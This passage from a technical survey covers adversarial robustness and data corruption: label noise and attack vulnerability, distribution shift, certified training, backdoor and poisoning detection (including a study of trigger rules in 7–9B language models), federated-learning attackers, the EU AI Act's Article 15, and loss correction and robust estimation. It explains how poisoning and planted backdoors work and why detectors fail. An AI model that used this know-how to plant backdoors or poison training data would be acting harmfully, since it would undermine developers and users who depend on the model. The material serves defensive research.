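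A small share of wrong training labels can be enough to make a network vulnerable to attack. Suppose all inputs fall into 100 equally common clusters, each containing only one class and small enough that an attacker can turn any input in it into any other. If 1% of 100,000 training labels are wrong at random, each cluster has about ten wrong labels on average, and the chance that a given cluster has none is about 1 in 23,000. If the network fits all the labels, an attacker can almost certainly make it fail in every cluster by turning inputs into mislabeled ones.

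The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues assumes that the data form clusters of roughly this kind. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed that assumption. Take any bounded region that contains a share μ of the inputs, and let N be the number of balls needed to cover it, each with half the radius of the attacker's largest change. If each label flips with probability η, it is enough to have

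m ≥ (8N / μη) × ln(2N/δ)

training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker can cause an error on at least μ/4 of all inputs, whichever classifier the developers use, provided it fits every training label. With N = 100, μ = 1, η = 1% and δ = 5%, about 660,000 examples guarantee that at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable.

For images, N is usually far too large for the theorem to apply. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that handwritten digits could require more than 10^784 examples, yet experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also prove that no theorem covering every distribution and every classifier could require much less data. On some distributions, a classifier can fit an enormous number of wrong labels and still resist almost all attacks, by giving the wrong answer only in a tiny area around each one. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend partly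 on how they learn, probably because they extend each wrong answer further than they need to.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea by randomising some labels in a set of handwritten digits. As they randomised more labels, errors under adversarial attack rose sharply, while errors on unaltered images rose much more slowly. In a simplified version of the task, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples. The network learned the wrong labels late, so stopping training early left fewer adversarial examples.

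Adversarial training also made networks fit fewer wrong labels. After the researchers randomised 15% of the digit labels, an adversarially trained network disagreed with 997 training labels, 994 of which had been randomised. But 15% of the full training set is about 9,000 labels, and only about 900 of those would have been correct by chance, so the network still fitted most of the wrong ones. Even removing every wrong label would not make networks secure, because they are vulnerable for other reasons too.

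When a model trained on wrong labels is then attacked at deployment, random label errors can be nearly as harmful as errors placed by an attacker. Paleka and Sanyal find that random flips guarantee at least half as much vulnerability as the most harmful placement of a limited number of wrong labels. This holds if the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor and the attacker at deployment can make changes twice as large. A saboteur who wants to make a model easier to attack may therefore gain little from choosing carefully which labels to corrupt.

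Human labeling mistakes appear to harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit human-annotated CIFAR-10 labels, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust to attack as networks trained on clean labels, while networks trained with random errors at the same rate were clearly less robust. People tended to mislabel unusual pictures, which few others resemble, so an attacker who starts from an ordinary picture is less likely to find a wrong label nearby.

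### Attacks on naturally shifted inputs

Researchers usually measure resistance to attack on pictures from the same distribution as the training data. But an attacker may alter a picture that is already foggy or comes from a new source. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 adversarially trained networks under such conditions, using 15 common corruptions and new collections of photographs.

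The table shows three of their networks for CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The figures for shifted pictures are averages over corruptions and new collections of pictures.

| Network | Original pictures | Shifted pictures | Original pictures, attacked | Shifted pictures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, the most robust on original pictures | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
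| HAT | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| FBF, a smaller network | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

The attack did more harm when the pictures had already shifted. It turned 24% of BDM's correct answers into errors on original pictures, but 42% on shifted ones. For FBF, the shares were 48% and 61%. A developer who measured the two problems separately and assumed that the attack would spoil the same share of correct answers on shifted pictures would expect BDM to score about 58% when both occurred, but it scored 44.4%.

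Across all the networks, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 to 27 percentage points when the pictures shifted, depending on the dataset and type of attack. Networks that were more robust on the original pictures usually remained more robust on the shifted ones, although they lost more points. This relationship was regular enough for Li and colleagues to estimate that existing methods could reach at most 43% accuracy under attack on shifted ImageNet pictures. More data, larger networks and data augmentation mostly gave little or no improvement beyond the trend, but a few variants of adversarial training looked more promising.

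Some severe failures occur despite the trend. HAT's accuracy under attack fell by 46 points when the pictures contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points. Its ranking fell from 22nd on the original pictures to 57th when the test included distribution shifts and unfamiliar types of attack.

The natural change can also come after the attack. When someone posts an altered picture online, the platform may process it before it reaches a detector of AI-generated media. This processing could erase the alteration, but an attacker can plan for it. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) tested attacks optimised to account for this processing, and found that laboratory tests on clean pictures substantially overestimated how well detectors would resist these attacks.

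### Guarantees against several corruptions

Defences designed for one corruption may fail when another is present, and developers often don't know which ones to expect. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, therefore account for three sources of error in a single training objective. The parameter α is the maximum share of training examples an attacker may have poisoned, and N is the set of changes an attacker can make to each input at deployment. The parameter r allows for sampling error, the difference between a finite training set and the distribution it came from.

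The objective is the worst average loss over all distributions within these limits. In practice, the method is adversarial training with the examples reweighted. Suppose nine examples in a batch of ten have an adversarial loss of 0.2 and one has a loss of 2. The ordinary average is 0.38. With α = 10% and no allowance for sampling error, the method moves one example's worth of weight from a low loss to the highest one, and the average becomes 0.56. This guards against the possibility that an easy example is fake and that the real data are harder. Co-Teaching does the opposite and treats the examples with high losses as the ones likely to be corrupted.

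Bennouna and colleagues prove that, for every model at once, this objective is at least as high as the model's loss at deployment, with probability at least

1 − e^(−rn + c)

where n is the number of training examples and c doesn't grow with n. The proof assumes that the clean examples are independent draws from the distribution that the attacker later alters, that the attacker poisons less than a share α of the data, and that all changes at deployment stay strictly inside N. The constant c does not depend on the number of parameters in the model, which is useful for large networks. It does depend on the range of possible inputs and labels, so it may be very large for images.

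The guarantee prevents the developers from underestimating the loss, but it doesn't ensure that the loss is low. It also applies to the exact objective, while the training algorithm only approximates the worst changes. In the experiments, the computed value stayed above the test loss when α was roughly equal to the true corruption rate or larger. Setting α too high made the model too conservative and reduced its performance. One of the main poisoning tests flipped labels at random, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who picks the examples.

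The new method takes less than 6% more computing time than adversarial training, which is already slow. Allowing for sampling error also reduced robust overfitting, in which errors under attack increase if adversarial training continues for too long. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training ended with an error rate of 53.9% under attack, compared with 49.6% for the new method. Stopping standard training early gave a lower rate, 46.9%, but developers would have to identify the right moment to stop.

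In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) study the more basic problem of estimating the clean distribution from corrupted data. An attacker can replace a share ε of the examples with anything (global corruption) and move the rest by a small amount, ρ on average (local corruption). They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn the estimate into the clean distribution.

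Each kind of corruption is fairly easy to handle alone. For global corruption, a standard algorithm that filters out suspicious examples is enough. For local corruption, no method can do fundamentally better than using the data as they are. The combination required a new algorithm, which removes up to a share ε of the data in order to reduce variation that is too large to be genuine, in several directions at once. Leaving out constants, its error is at most

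√(kε) + ρ + sampling error

where k is the number of dimensions in which the estimate has to be accurate. The data can have more dimensions than this. The result assumes that the clean data have a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, and it requires more examples as the number of dimensions grows.

The bridge sensors' readings had a standard deviation of 10 cm, so if 5% of the readings are false, the first term of the formula is √0.05 × 10, or about 2.2 cm. If the other sensors have drifted by an average of 1 cm, the total is about 3.2 cm, multiplied by the missing constant. The earlier limit of 0.7 cm was lower because it assumed that honest errors follow a normal distribution, while this result assumes only that their spread is limited. For the joint distribution of ten such measurements, the first term rises to 7.1 cm. Halving the sampling error then takes about 1,000 times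 as much data, compared with about four times as much when k is 1.

Nietert and colleagues show that a learner can use the estimate to choose a model with limited excess loss, but only if the model depends on the data through k linear combinations of the inputs and its loss changes gradually. This covers linear regression but not deep networks in general. They note that the approach of Bennouna and colleagues, which applies to deep networks, lacks a proof that its error is as small as possible.

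Neither method gives useful protection against heavy fog in every photograph, because the fog affects far more than a small share of the examples and changes each one far more than a typical adversarial attack does. An N large enough to include the fog would also include changes that turn one sign into another, and increasing ρ enough to include it would raise the limit on the error by the same amount.

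## Can the data show whether a corruption was natural or adversarial?

A developer who finds wrong labels in a training set may want to know whether someone put them there on purpose. A careless annotator needs clearer instructions, while a saboteur has to lose access and may already be preparing another attack. The labels often can't show which of the two was responsible. Suppose 201 of the 400 level-crossing signs in a training set have the wrong label. A saboteur could have mislabelled those 201 deliberately, or an annotator who misunderstood the rule could have mislabelled them before a colleague took over. If the resulting files are identical, no method that reads only the file can distinguish the two causes.

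Statisticians call a cause identifiable if different causes always produce different distributions of data. The cause of a corruption usually isn't identifiable. Different clean populations can look alike after corruption, as in the rearrest example, and different processes can turn the same clean population into the same corrupted data.

The data can still make one cause more likely. Suppose developers believe that one dataset in 1,000 has been sabotaged, that a saboteur would produce this pattern of errors half the time, and that honest mistakes would produce it in one dataset in 1,000. The pattern then raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to about 33%. If honest mistakes would instead produce it in one dataset in 20, the probability rises to only about 1%. The same labels therefore lead to different conclusions depending on how often honest mistakes are assumed to produce the pattern.

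### Planted triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the clean data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a feature already in the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. But an uncorrupted dataset could also contain correctly labelled cats in hats. ImageNet also has a trigger that nobody planted, because adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model predict "tennis ball".

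Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, but attackers have designed poison that doesn't. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a larger object, such as a hat. Still others assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones, but it may do so when the poisoned pictures have correct labels.

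Khaddaj and colleagues assume that a backdoor's trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. A backdoor needs a strong trigger to work, and if some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use that feature instead.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack. From these they calculated how much each training picture affected the predictions for every other, and searched for groups that strongly reinforced one another. They then removed the 10% of pictures that appeared most often in such groups, or 20% in one test. Across eight attacks, accuracy on pictures with the trigger, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3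 percentage points.

The assumption at first failed in one test, where 5% of the pictures were poisoned. Each random half of the data contained so many poisoned pictures that adding another made no difference, so the trigger appeared to have no strength. Training on random 30% subsets instead solved the problem, but the researchers could recognise the failure because they had planted the trigger themselves.

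The method finds strong features, whatever their origin. It removes the top 10% of pictures, and in three of the tests only 1.5% of the data was poisoned, so at least 85% of the pictures it removed were clean. It would also remove 10% of a dataset that nobody had tampered with.

### What a detector has to assume

Even the simpler question of whether anyone has changed the data can be impossible to answer. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a setting in which a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces some of the training data. The detector sees the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly, but doesn't know how the attacker chooses the poisoned examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and an attack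 for which it does no better than guessing, even if clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap.

Suppose clean photographs are drawn from a trillion equally likely pictures, and an attacker secretly picks a billion of them and uses only those. A poisoned sample of 10,000 photographs has a 95% chance of containing no repeats. Without the attacker's list, nobody could distinguish a sample with no repeats from a clean one.

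If the number of possible examples is finite, detection becomes possible once the dataset is large enough. Pichler and colleagues calculate the minimum dataset size for a detector that is wrong at most 10% of the time, when the clean and poisoned distributions overlap by at most 0.1%. The Adult income dataset has 45,000 records, but the minimum for data of that kind is at least a billion. For small images of handwritten digits, it is at least 10^942. Extra clean examples can't lower these figures, because the detector in the proof already knows the clean distribution.

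The proof concerns detectors that must work against every possible attack, so it doesn't rule out detecting particular attacks. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker or the data. They also criticise the evidence for existing detectors, because almost all the papers they reviewed test only backdoored models and don't report how often the method flags clean models.

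Other results also depend on assumptions. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows that adversarial training can reveal a backdoor in a training set under certain conditions, and that some learning problems don't allow a successful backdoor. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives a limit on how often a test misses poisoned data, but the test needs a trusted clean dataset whose minimum size is unknown. Even with this limit, the test may also flag data with natural faults.

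Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker plants a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, others can work it out. The attacker's training procedure has to learn the rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both performed no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

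This is useful after an incident, but it requires a representative set of inputs that the defender has already identified as triggers or non-triggers. It also recovers the rule without revealing whether anyone designed it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that stay hidden, but it assumes an attacker who controls the training process and not just the labels. It points out that only the holder of a secret key can use such a backdoor, while anyone can exploit a model's natural weaknesses. An investigator without the key can't check for that difference.

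### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary models contain many triggers like the tennis ball. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded models, all trained normally on clean data. They looked for fixed changes that would make a model give the same wrong answer for many inputs without misleading a person. They found 315 such changes, with at least one in every model.

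Tao and colleagues describe natural backdoors, which no attacker planted. In an ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of a picture produced a chosen wrong answer for 93.82% of the validation photographs. A patch that attackers had planted in another model was five times as large. In a model that judged film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the verdict on 90% of test reviews. The researchers attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the datasets, and partly to the models' design and training.

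Finding a trigger is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Suppose 1% of downloadable models are poisoned, and a scanner finds a trigger in every poisoned model and in 20% of the others. A model with a detected trigger then has only a 4.8% chance of being poisoned. Tao and colleagues' search found triggers in all the normal models, so a positive result from it wouldn't raise the probability. Scanners designed for planted triggers found at most 65 of the 315. They are better at separating the two causes, but they miss weaknesses an attacker could use.

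The same object can serve as both a natural and a planted trigger. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes how to search ImageNet and similar collections for objects that often appear beside the labelled one. Relabelling those photographs turns the object into a planted trigger, although every picture is genuine.

### Real change and injected change

When a model learns from a continuous stream of data, any change in the data could be natural or adversarial. A drift detector monitors the stream, often by tracking the model's errors, and signals when the model should learn from recent examples instead of old ones. An attacker who injects false examples can make the model adapt to a change that never happened, or slow its adaptation to a real one. False examples can also use up the labelling budget because they look new and informative.

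Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) designed a detector for this situation in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. A small neural network learns to reproduce recent examples with their labels. The detector measures the network's error in reproducing each new batch and signals drift when the earlier trend in these errors no longer helps predict the next one. To resist poisoning, the detector limits the influence of extreme examples on the network and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

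The detector separates real drift from attacks using Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that real drift will become more and more common in the stream, while attacks will come and go and make up a small share of it. But a patient attacker could imitate real drift by adding false examples gradually, and a real change could stay rare. For example, if the level-crossing rule changes and only 4% of photographs show the sign, a detector that ignores small groups of unusual examples might ignore the new rule.

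On 12 data streams, models that used this detector stayed more accurate under simulated attack than models that used any of five earlier ones. But one of the two simulated attacks flipped 5–25% of the labels at random, which is how researchers usually simulate careless annotators. The other inserted up to 100 small artificial patterns of 250 examples each. Neither simulated an attacker who had studied the detector. The results are good evidence that the detector tolerates corruption, but they don't show that it can tell whether the corruption was malicious.

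Leest and colleagues use the pipeline's own records, such as which customers had no match in a failed database join, to separate a changed population from a faulty pipeline. Their method calculates the failure rate in the current data, blanks out the same share of entries in older labelled data, and fills the gaps as the live system would. It then reweights the customers in the older data to match the current ones, using only fields that the fault didn't affect. Running the model on this reconstructed data gives an estimate of the model's current performance.

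The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score when values were missing and the population had also changed.

| What the estimate assumes | Twelve benchmark datasets | Music subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.048 | 0.112 | 0.029 |
| Only the population changed | 0.040 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Only the recording changed | 0.122 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| Both changed, and each is reproduced separately | 0.026 | 0.068 | 0.034 |

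Reproducing both changes gave the best estimate in most comparisons, though not for the F1 score on loan defaults. It also helped show which faults were worth repairing. In a simulation of twelve weeks at the music service, a failed join affected many customers in one week, but repairing it would have gained little, and a faulty table of payment types mattered more. Two weeks later, the model's performance dropped sharply for an unknown reason unrelated to the simulated faults, and the method did not detect the drop.

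The method doesn't infer the cause from the customer data. The experiments mostly assume that the pipeline's records already identify every fault correctly, and they include no attacker. Breaking the join on purpose would leave the same record as breaking it by accident. Thousands of fake inactive accounts would probably look like a change in the population.

### Honest participants who look like attackers

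In federated learning, many devices train one model without sharing their data. Each device calculates how the model should change to fit its own examples and sends that update to a server, which combines the updates. The server can't inspect the examples, so it has to judge each device by its updates.

Suppose 25 cars train the road-sign classifier, and one number in each update concerns level crossings. Twenty cars drive in a city with no crossings and send 0, while the other five send 1. The average is 0.2 and the median is 0. The 25 numbers are the same whether the five cars belong to an attacker or to honest drivers in the countryside, so they can't show which is the case. The median is the better choice if there is an attacker, but if the drivers are honest, it deletes everything the fleet has learned about level crossings.

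Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured this loss in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, where "Byzantine" participants are those that may send anything. They compared plain averaging with four rules that limit the influence of unusual updates. Krum picks the one update closest to its neighbours. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each number separately, and the geometric median finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping keeps every update but shortens those far from an initial guess. In the first two columns of results, 20 honest participants learned to read handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others.

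| Rule | Honest, similar data | Honest, unequal data | 5 of 25 are attackers, unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

Three of the rules lost 8 to 17 percentage points of accuracy with no attacker present. The resulting models had learned the most common digits but not the rest.

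The attackers in the last column copied one honest participant. The copies gave that participant's data too much weight, and no filter could remove them because each was a normal update. When all participants had similar data, every rule kept 90–93% accuracy under the same attack. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest averaging the updates in small random groups before applying a rule. The averages of honest groups then resemble one another more closely, but each attacker can spoil a whole group's average.

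Plain averaging can be the safer choice if attackers have limited power. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies participants who run the training software correctly on data with false labels, such as users who mark spam as legitimate mail. False labels can distort an update only by a limited amount because the inputs are still genuine. If a fifth of the participants each send an update at most 1 unit from the correct average, they can move the overall average by at most 0.2 units.

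Peng and colleagues prove that when honest participants' data differ enough, averaging has a smaller error than the leading outlier-resistant rules. No method could reduce that error by more than a constant factor, whatever the share of poisoned participants. The result relies on the limit on each update, so it doesn't cover participants who can send any numbers they like. Whoever runs the server can therefore choose a sensible rule without knowing which participants are malicious, but they need to know what a malicious participant could do.

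### Evidence from outside the data

Records of how data was produced can distinguish between causes that leave identical data, though each kind of record gives only limited information. A cryptographic hash can show that a file has changed since the hash was recorded, but not why. A digital signature shows which key signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the contents are true, because a saboteur with a valid account can sign false labels.

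Access logs are better evidence of intent. Sabotage is much more likely if one account entered all 201 wrong level-crossing labels in ten minutes, after looking up which labels the model depended on most. It is less likely if the errors came from 40 annotators who had all read the same outdated instructions. Logs can also be misleading, because an attacker may have stolen the account or edited the log. Still, falsifying both the log and the labels is harder than falsifying the labels alone.

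A trusted reference sample shows what the data should have been. Experts could relabel 200 randomly chosen photographs to estimate the error rate and see which signs the errors affect. This can reveal that the data is wrong and the world hasn't changed, but not whether someone corrupted the data deliberately.

Investigators also need to know how the evidence was selected. Suppose a city has 10,000 signs with ordinary stickers, and each sticker has a 1% chance of fooling the classifier. About 100 stickers will fool it. If investigators collect only the signs that the classifier misread, every sticker they find will be in a position that fools it, as if an attacker had tested the positions first. They can avoid mistaking these stickers for an attack by counting the harmless ones as well.

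### How official texts draw the line

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup plans. It also covers systems that keep learning after release, whose biased outputs could affect later inputs. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The attacks it names include data poisoning and adversarial examples.

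These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and a year later to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in March 2025, classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. These categories are useful once investigators suspect an attacker, but they don't apply to random label errors, which have no goal behind them.

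Developers covered by Article 15 have to prepare for both faults and attacks, whether or not they can prove what caused an incident. The boundary is less clear for insiders, because an annotator who enters false labels through an authorised account is attacking the training data but may not be an "unauthorised third party".

### When the cause stays unknown

Developers can often measure the harm a corruption is doing now without knowing its cause, but predicting future harm is harder. A faulty camera will probably keep failing in much the same way, so retraining the classifier on its pictures may solve the problem. An attacker, however, can respond by looking for a new weakness in the retrained classifier.

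Suppose developers randomly assign two equally accurate stop-sign classifiers to a large number of districts. One classifier relies on the word and the other on the red border. Mud should cover the word about as often in both groups of districts. If damage to the word is common only where the classifier relies on it, someone is probably damaging signs to fool the classifier.

A negative result would be less informative, because the attacker might not know which classifier a district uses or might need months to adapt. The experiment also can't explain corruption that entered the training data before either classifier existed. And people can react to a model without wanting it to fail, for example by cleaning the signs that cars keep missing.

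## How should corrupted training data be repaired or withstood?

Developers can sometimes repair training data without knowing who corrupted it. If they know that annotators miss one stop sign in five, they can adjust the training to compensate, whether the annotators were careless or dishonest. If they know only that at most 1% of the examples are corrupt, they can choose a training method that limits the harm from any corruption of that size. Repair can remove the harm entirely when its assumptions hold, but an attacker has an incentive to break them. Protecting a finished model from altered inputs requires other defences, such as adversarial training.

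### Correcting the loss for wrong labels

Suppose annotators record 20% of "must stop" signs (the positive label) as "need not stop" (the negative label) and never make the opposite mistake. For any prediction, loss(+) is the loss if the true label is positive and loss(−) is the loss if it is negative. Developers see only the recorded labels, so they need a corrected loss that they can calculate from those labels and whose average over the labeling errors equals the loss on the true labels.

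The annotators record every true negative correctly, so the corrected loss for a recorded negative has to be loss(−). They record 80% of true positives as positive and 20% as negative, so the corrected losses must satisfy:

0.8 × corrected loss(+) + 0.2 × loss(−) = loss(+)

Solving for the unknown term gives:

corrected loss(+) = [loss(+) − 0.2 × loss(−)] / 0.8

With the 0-or-1 loss, a classifier that answers "need not stop" to a real stop sign should have an average loss of 1. Its corrected loss is 1.25 when the annotators got the label right and 0 when they didn't, which averages to 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 1. If it answers "must stop", the corrected losses are −0.25 and 1, which average to 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.

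Van Rooyen and Williamson give the formula for any pair of flip rates. If annotators flip a share p of positives and a share q of negatives, then:

corrected loss(+) = [(1 − q) × loss(+) − p × loss(−)] / (1 − p − q)

Swapping the positive and negative labels, along with the two rates, gives the corrected loss for a recorded negative. The formula fails when p and q add up to 1, because annotators are then equally likely to record "must stop" for either kind of sign, and the labels contain no information.

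The correction makes the losses more variable, so the learner needs more data. In van Rooyen and Williamson's upper bound, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the largest corrected loss, which is 1.25 here instead of 1. By that measure, a noisy label is worth about 64% as much as a clean one, so developers on a fixed budget benefit from buying noisy labels instead of clean ones only if they are more than about 36% cheaper.

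Negative losses can cause trouble in neural networks. Networks usually train with a loss that has no upper limit and rises steeply as the model grows confident in a wrong answer. Iacovissi and colleagues note that the corrected version of such a loss may have no lower limit. A network that can memorise its training set can then keep lowering the corrected loss by becoming more confident about each recorded positive, without improving on new photographs.

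### Estimating the flip rates

The most direct way to estimate flip rates is to have experts check a sample. If they confirm that 200 photographs show "must stop" signs, and the annotators had labelled 40 of them "need not stop", the estimated flip rate is 20%, plus or minus about 5.5 percentage points.

Developers can also estimate the flip rates from the noisy data alone. In 2017, Patrini and colleagues proposed training a network on the noisy labels and then finding, for each class, the example that the network assigns to it most confidently. If the example chosen for stop signs really is a stop sign, and the network gives the label "must stop" an 80% probability, the flip rate for stop signs is about 20%. Yu and colleagues use such estimates to correct for label shift. The method assumes that the network's probabilities are accurate and that annotators mislabel the clearest stop sign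 as often as any other, which they probably don't.

A wrong estimate of the flip rate leaves some of the noise in place. If the true rate is 30% and the developers assume 20%, the corrected loss for a real stop sign averages 0.875 × loss(+) + 0.125 × loss(−), as if the flip rate were 12.5% and no correction had been applied.

The correction assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, so an attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt can defeat it even when the developers know the average flip rate exactly. If the training set has 5,000 "must stop" signs, 400 of them at level crossings, flipping 201 of those 400 labels is enough to mislead an uncorrected learner. The correction raises that number only to 209. The average flip rate among "must stop" signs is then only about 4%, so the formula adjusts every label slightly when it should discount the level-crossing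 labels entirely.

### Why the correction fails for corrupt inputs

Iacovissi and colleagues extend loss correction to label errors that depend on the input as well as the true label. They use Bayes' rule, rather than inverting the kernel's matrix, to calculate how likely each true label is given the recorded one. In the example with 20% of positives flipped and equally common classes, one in six recorded negatives is really positive. The corrected loss for a recorded negative would therefore be one sixth of loss(+) plus five sixths of loss(−), which can't fall below zero if the original losses don't.

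One in six is only an average. A label of "need not stop" is almost certainly wrong if the photograph plainly shows a stop sign, and almost certainly right if it plainly shows some other sign. To calculate the probability of a wrong label for each photograph, the developers would need to know the relation between photographs and labels, which is what they are training the classifier to learn.

Iacovissi and colleagues prove that when inputs are corrupted, reweighting the loss on a single prediction isn't enough to correct for the corruption. A blurred photograph, for example, could have come from many different clear ones, and the classifier might make a different prediction for each. The correction therefore has to average over the classifier's predictions for all the clear photographs that could have produced the blurred one. Even then, it guarantees only that the best model on the corrupted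 data will match the loss scores of the best model on clean data, and the two models may still give quite different predictions.

Their proof also assumes that a suitable corrected loss exists, without establishing when it does. They advise against simple loss correction when developers are unsure what kind of input noise they have. This is a sensible reading of the theorem, but the theorem concerns full recovery of the clean problem, and a developer might settle for a correction that helps a little.

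### Weighting the examples

Importance weighting corrects for the wrong mixture of inputs. Each training example gets the weight

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

where P_use and P_train are the frequencies of that kind of input in use and in training. Multiplying the training frequency by the weight gives the frequency in use, so the weighted average loss on the training distribution equals the average loss in use. In the night-delivery example, the 10% of training photographs that are dark get a weight of 6, and the rest get 0.44. The classifier errs on 20% of dark photographs and 2% of daylight ones. The weighted error is therefore 0.1 × 6 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.44 × 2%, or 12.8%, which is the true rate after the shift.

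Like loss correction, the adjustment reduces precision. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 photographs with these weights are about as informative as 2,600 unweighted ones, because the result depends heavily on the 1,000 dark photographs.

The same calculation can undo selection bias. If half of all dark photographs fail to upload, the developers can count each surviving one twice. This works only if the chance of failure depends on darkness alone. Suppose the training set should contain 500 dark photographs of "must stop" signs and 500 of other signs, but uploads fail for 80% of the "must stop" signs and 20% of the others. Half of the photographs still fail overall, leaving 100 "must stop" signs and 400 others. Counting each one twice brings the total back to 1,000, but "must stop" signs make up 20% of it instead of 50%.

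Weighting the training examples can't make up for ones that are missing altogether, so an attacker can defeat it with a new kind of input, such as a sign with stickers on it.

An attacker can also exploit the weights. Because weighting magnifies label errors on dark photographs, flipping labels there can do more damage. Someone who can send the system fake inputs could also choose which examples get large weights, because developers estimate P_use from the inputs it receives.

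### Trimming and robust estimation

Other methods require only a limit on how much of the data is corrupted, not a model of the corruption. The simplest is trimming. In the example of the 5 m bridge, genuine readings had a standard deviation of 10 cm and 5% of all readings were falsely reported as 7 m, which raised the average by 10 cm. If the engineers discard the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of the readings before averaging, they remove all the false readings and an equal number of low genuine ones, and the average of the rest is only about 1.1 cm too high. False readings closer to the genuine ones would not raise this average further, because lowering a reading never raises a trimmed average.

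This protection ends abruptly when the share of false readings exceeds the assumed limit. If 10% of the readings are falsely recorded as 7 m and the engineers still trim 5% from each end, half of the false readings remain and the estimate is about 12 cm too high. If the false readings are 25 m instead, the estimate is more than a metre too high.

Training data has many dimensions, which makes outliers harder to recognise. Suppose each example consists of 10,000 independent measurements with a standard deviation of 1. A genuine example typically lies 100 units from the average. If an attacker shifts 5% of the examples by 10 units in the same direction, those examples will typically lie about 100.5 units from the original average, well within the normal range, but they will move the average by 0.5 units.

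The shift is easy to see along the right direction, where it raises the variance from 1 to 5.75. Diakonikolas and colleagues published an algorithm in 2016 that searches for directions with too much variance, removes examples that lie far out along them and repeats until the variance looks normal. An attacker can avoid notice by shifting the examples less, but if the algorithm accepts a variance of up to 1.1, the largest shift it would miss is about 1.45 units, which moves the average by only 0.07. The algorithm doesn't need to catch every false example, because the ones it misses can't move the average much.

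In 2019 Diakonikolas and colleagues applied the same idea to training with a method called Sever. It looks for outliers among the examples' gradients, which show how each example would change the model, rather than among the examples themselves. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the clean data, mainly that genuine gradients don't vary too much. Real data can violate that assumption even without an attacker. Like the median in federated learning, Sever may discard genuine data from a small group that differs from the rest.

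### Voting among models trained on separate data

Robust estimation limits the damage to a model's average performance, but it doesn't show whether an attacker has changed the prediction for a particular input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a separate guarantee for each input. The method splits the training set into parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote.

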